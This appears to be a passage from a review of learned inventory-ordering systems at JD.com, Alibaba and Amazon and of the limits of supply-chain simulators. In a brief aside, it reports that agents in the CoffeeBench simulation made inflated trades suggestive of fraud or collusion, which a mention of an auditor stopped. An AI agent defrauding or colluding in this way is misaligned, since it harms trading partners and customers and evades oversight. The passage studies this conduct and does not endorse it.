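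The classic beer game has no seasonal demand and doesn't charge the factory for changing its output, so it leaves out two reasons why real firms smooth their orders. It also represents only one kind of amplification, the response to a surprise. Bray and Mendelson attribute 51% of the amplification to changes in demand that firms learned of less than three months ahead, but 30% to changes they could see coming more than nine months ahead. Agents that are good at handling surprises might do little to reduce the amplification from changes known that far ahead.

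### Field tests at JD.com and Alibaba

The best documented field tests come from two Chinese online retailers. *ORPR* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network that orders stock for JD.com. The company first trained it to imitate good orders that the researchers had calculated from past demand, then improved it with reinforcement learning. In September 2025, the network took over the ordering of 331 snack products for 30 days. The researchers compared these products with similar ones that JD.com's existing algorithm continued to order.

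*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that now places orders for every product Alibaba manages on its Tmall site, more than a million combinations of product and warehouse. It follows an order-up-to policy, in which a neural network sets a target and the system orders enough to bring stock on hand plus stock on order up to it, so it can't easily leave out orders that haven't arrived yet.

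Both companies measure product availability and turnover time, which is roughly how many days a unit stays in stock. The table shows the changes under the learned systems.

| Measurement | Compared with | Turnover time | Days in stock (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD.com, simulation before the test | Existing algorithm, same past demand | −1.7 days | +0.87 |
| JD.com, September 2025 | Matched products | −5.3 days | +2.29 |
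| JD.com, adjusted for the previous September | Matched products | −4.1 days | +0.47 |
| Alibaba, pilot in July 2024 | Other imported products | −9.5 days | +0.83 |
| Alibaba, imported products, April 2025 | Simulation of the old system | −1 day | No clear change |
| Alibaba, domestic products, April 2025 | Simulation of the old system | −2 days | No clear change |

JD.com's gain in the field test was much larger than the simulation had predicted, but the two figures cover different sets of products. The simulation used 5,319 snack products, while managers picked the 331 products for the field test.

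Adjusting for the previous year greatly reduces both benefits. The test products were in stock 2.29 percentage points more often than the matched ones, but the adjusted difference is only 0.47 points. Most of the advantage must therefore have existed a year earlier, when the old algorithm ordered both groups. The saving in holding costs falls from 30% to about 15%, based on a rise over the year of 3.7% for the test products and 22% for the matched ones.

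Zhao and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that their system caused the remaining gains, but the comparison has weaknesses. Managers preferred products whose automatic orders people rarely changed, while the matching considered only turnover and demand. If people interfered more with the matched products, the test partly measured the effect of less human interference. The matched products also came from the same categories, so some may have been substitutes. A customer who finds one brand of cake in stock may not buy another, which then stays on the shelf longer. This would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

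Alibaba's results show even more clearly how much the choice of products matters. For the pilot, the company picked the 10% of imported products with the most room for improvement. Products chosen because they are doing badly often recover somewhat on their own. When the system took over all imported products nine months later, the estimated gain was 1 day, compared with 9.5 days in the pilot.

By then there was no comparison group left among the imported products, so Xie and colleagues simulated how the old system would have performed with the delivery times that actually occurred. They therefore compared real results for the new system with simulated results for the old one. If the simulator makes policies look a day worse than they are, the gain for imported products disappears. Simulating the new system as well and comparing that simulation with its real results would reveal such an error.

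The researchers estimate that the April rollout cut inventory by 350 million yuan, 7% of an assumed 5 billion, and saves about 13 million yuan a year in capital costs. In July and August 2025, turnover time for imported products was 20% shorter than a year earlier, but they acknowledge that other changes could have contributed.

Neither company assigned products to the new system at random. Together, the results are still good evidence that learned ordering can reduce stock without causing more shortages. Gains of one to four days are more believable than the larger figures.

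### What Amazon's experience adds

Amazon's researchers trained ordering policies on the company's past data. *Deep Inventory Management* (Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues, 2022) reports that their preferred method beat other forms of reinforcement learning and a standard inventory formula in simulation and in real deployments.

In a later Amazon project, Wang and colleagues tested the simulator itself by checking their simulator-trained forecasts of inbound volume against past deployments. They found that correcting the forecasts with a little real data as it came in improved them by 4% to 6%. Few simulation studies make this kind of check, but a good forecast of volume doesn't prove that the simulator predicts costs or shortages equally well.

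Live experiments in a supply chain are slow and hard to interpret. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) explains that changing the colour of text on a website affects sales immediately, while a new supply-chain policy can take much longer to affect the results that matter. A 30-day test like JD.com's may therefore end before some of the effects appear. The results of a policy change also often conflict, for example when it raises revenue but needs more investment.

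### When replaying the past is a valid test

All three companies train or test their systems by replaying historical data. The simulator takes the demand that occurred, applies a new ordering policy, and calculates the stock and sales that would have followed. This method is attractive because real demand includes holiday effects, trends and sudden jumps that an invented distribution might lack.

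Replay is valid only if the firm's orders don't affect the recorded data. Madeka and colleagues state the condition precisely. For each product and week they record four things,

*s*ₜ = (demand, lead time, selling price, purchase cost),

and assume that nothing the firm does influences any of them. The same sequence *s*₁, *s*₂, … would then have occurred under any policy, so one record can test them all. For a large retailer buying one product among thousands, this may be close to the truth. Madeka and colleagues argue that even the retailer's prices qualify, because it mostly matches its competitors' prices.

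The records still need correcting because they leave out demand that went unmet while a product was out of stock. Amazon estimates this missed demand from page views. If 5% of visitors buy a product when it is in stock, and 60 people view it after it has sold out, Amazon adds 3 units to its estimate of demand. Alibaba extrapolates from the time of day when the product sold out.

Other records depend on the inventory policy in use at the time, even within one company. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) gives the example of a retailer with 10 units in New York and none in Los Angeles. When customers in Los Angeles buy 4 units, the retailer ships them across the country at high cost. A new policy that keeps 5 units in each city would serve those customers locally, but the old records contain few local shipments to show what that would cost.

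Replay fails more seriously once suppliers or rivals react. Suppose the supplier in the earlier example divides 100 units every week in proportion to the orders it receives. Retailers A and B each need and order 80 units but receive 50, and unfilled orders lapse. A's records therefore show that the supplier delivers 62.5% of whatever A orders. In a replay, A could satisfy all its customers by ordering 128 units, because 62.5% of 128 is 80.

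| | A orders | B orders | A receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Replay of A's new policy | 128 | – | 80 |
| Reality, before B reacts | 128 | 80 | 62 |
| Reality, after B does the same | 128 | 128 | 50 |

The replay predicts that A will gain 30 units a week, but A gains none. The supplier now receives orders for 256 units, although customers want only 160. More historical data wouldn't fix the prediction, because the records don't show how B responds to a policy that A has never used.

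Replaying historical data can't test whether firms' agents coordinate, because coordination problems consist of firms and customers reacting to each other. MABIM uses real demand data, but its demand follows the historical record however often products are out of stock. None of the 12 earlier benchmarks and studies that Barati and Hu compare with their own lets service quality change future demand.

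Researchers who use realistic demand don't see how trading partners would react. A simulation in which every firm has its own agent includes those reactions, but the partners are invented and may not behave like real firms. To learn how real partners react, someone has to change a policy in a real market and record what the other firms do.

### AI agents from separate firms

In each of the tests at JD.com, Alibaba and Amazon, one company's software decided how much that company should buy. None of the tests involved AI agents from separate firms dealing with each other, or automated negotiation with suppliers, so they don't measure what happens to prices, costs or deliveries when one firm's agent bargains with another's.

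It is harder to say how many such systems exist elsewhere. *Will bots take over the supply chain?* (Xu, Mak and Brintrup, 2021) reviews 132 papers on software agents for supply chains, excluding those mainly about simulation. It reports that industry had been slow to adopt such agents, although researchers had proposed them since the early 2000s. The usual explanations were immature technology, difficulty connecting agents to firms' existing information systems, and a lack of trust in AI.

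The largest group of connected papers in the review dealt with negotiation, bidding and electronic supply, so lack of research was not the obstacle to adoption. But the review ends in December 2020, before language models could negotiate in ordinary business language, and adoption may have grown a great deal since. Xu and colleagues also thought one obstacle was shrinking, because shared digital ledgers could let firms exchange data without connecting their internal systems.

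A convincing field test would let an agent negotiate with a randomly chosen half of a company's suppliers, while staff negotiate with the rest. It should record both sides' profits as well as the buyer's savings. Otherwise, as in *CoffeeBench*, profit shifted from the suppliers to the buyer could look like better coordination. If the suppliers used agents too, the test would have to run long enough for both sides to adjust.

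### What simulators leave out, and which way it matters

Real firms limit their own order swings by contract. The construction machinery maker Caterpillar promised its suppliers not to change an order for three months after placing it. It also shared its forecasts and asked suppliers for written plans to cope with the bullwhip effect. Bray and Mendelson estimate that the amplification of its non-seasonal demand fell from about 80% of demand variance before 2000 to a few percent afterwards, though it isn't known how much of the drop was due to the promise. Simulators without such contracts probably exaggerate order swings. They may also exaggerate how quickly firms can adapt, because a firm that has frozen its orders can't cut them when demand falls.

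Most simulations also leave out legal penalties, which probably makes fraud and collusion more common in them than among real firms. In *CoffeeBench*, one sentence about an auditor stopped the inflated trades. Competition law can also restrict what rivals tell each other, so a simulation in which competing retailers freely share their prices and plans may overstate how much real firms could gain from sharing information.

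Real firms probably cooperate more than agents that meet for 12 or 20 periods, because their relationships last longer. A supplier that expects ten more years of business has a reason to deliver on time during a shortage, even when another customer offers more. Short games mostly remove that incentive, so they are likely to understate cooperation and may also understate collusion.

In most simulations, nobody checks the agent's orders. At JD.com, people can change or reject the system's orders, and the company tracks how often they do. A manager would probably stop an order for 50 times the usual quantity, so simulations are likely to exaggerate the worst losses. But managers also overrule good orders, so simulations may also overstate the average benefit a firm gets from its system.

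Simulated firms usually share true information. Croson and Donohue's stock chart was accurate, as is the information in most of the language-model studies. Real firms, however, have reasons to exaggerate. Bray and Mendelson cite two studies of the semiconductor industry that found inefficient gaming between customers and the producer that fills their orders. Simulations in which firms report honestly therefore probably overstate the value of sharing information, especially when goods are scarce.
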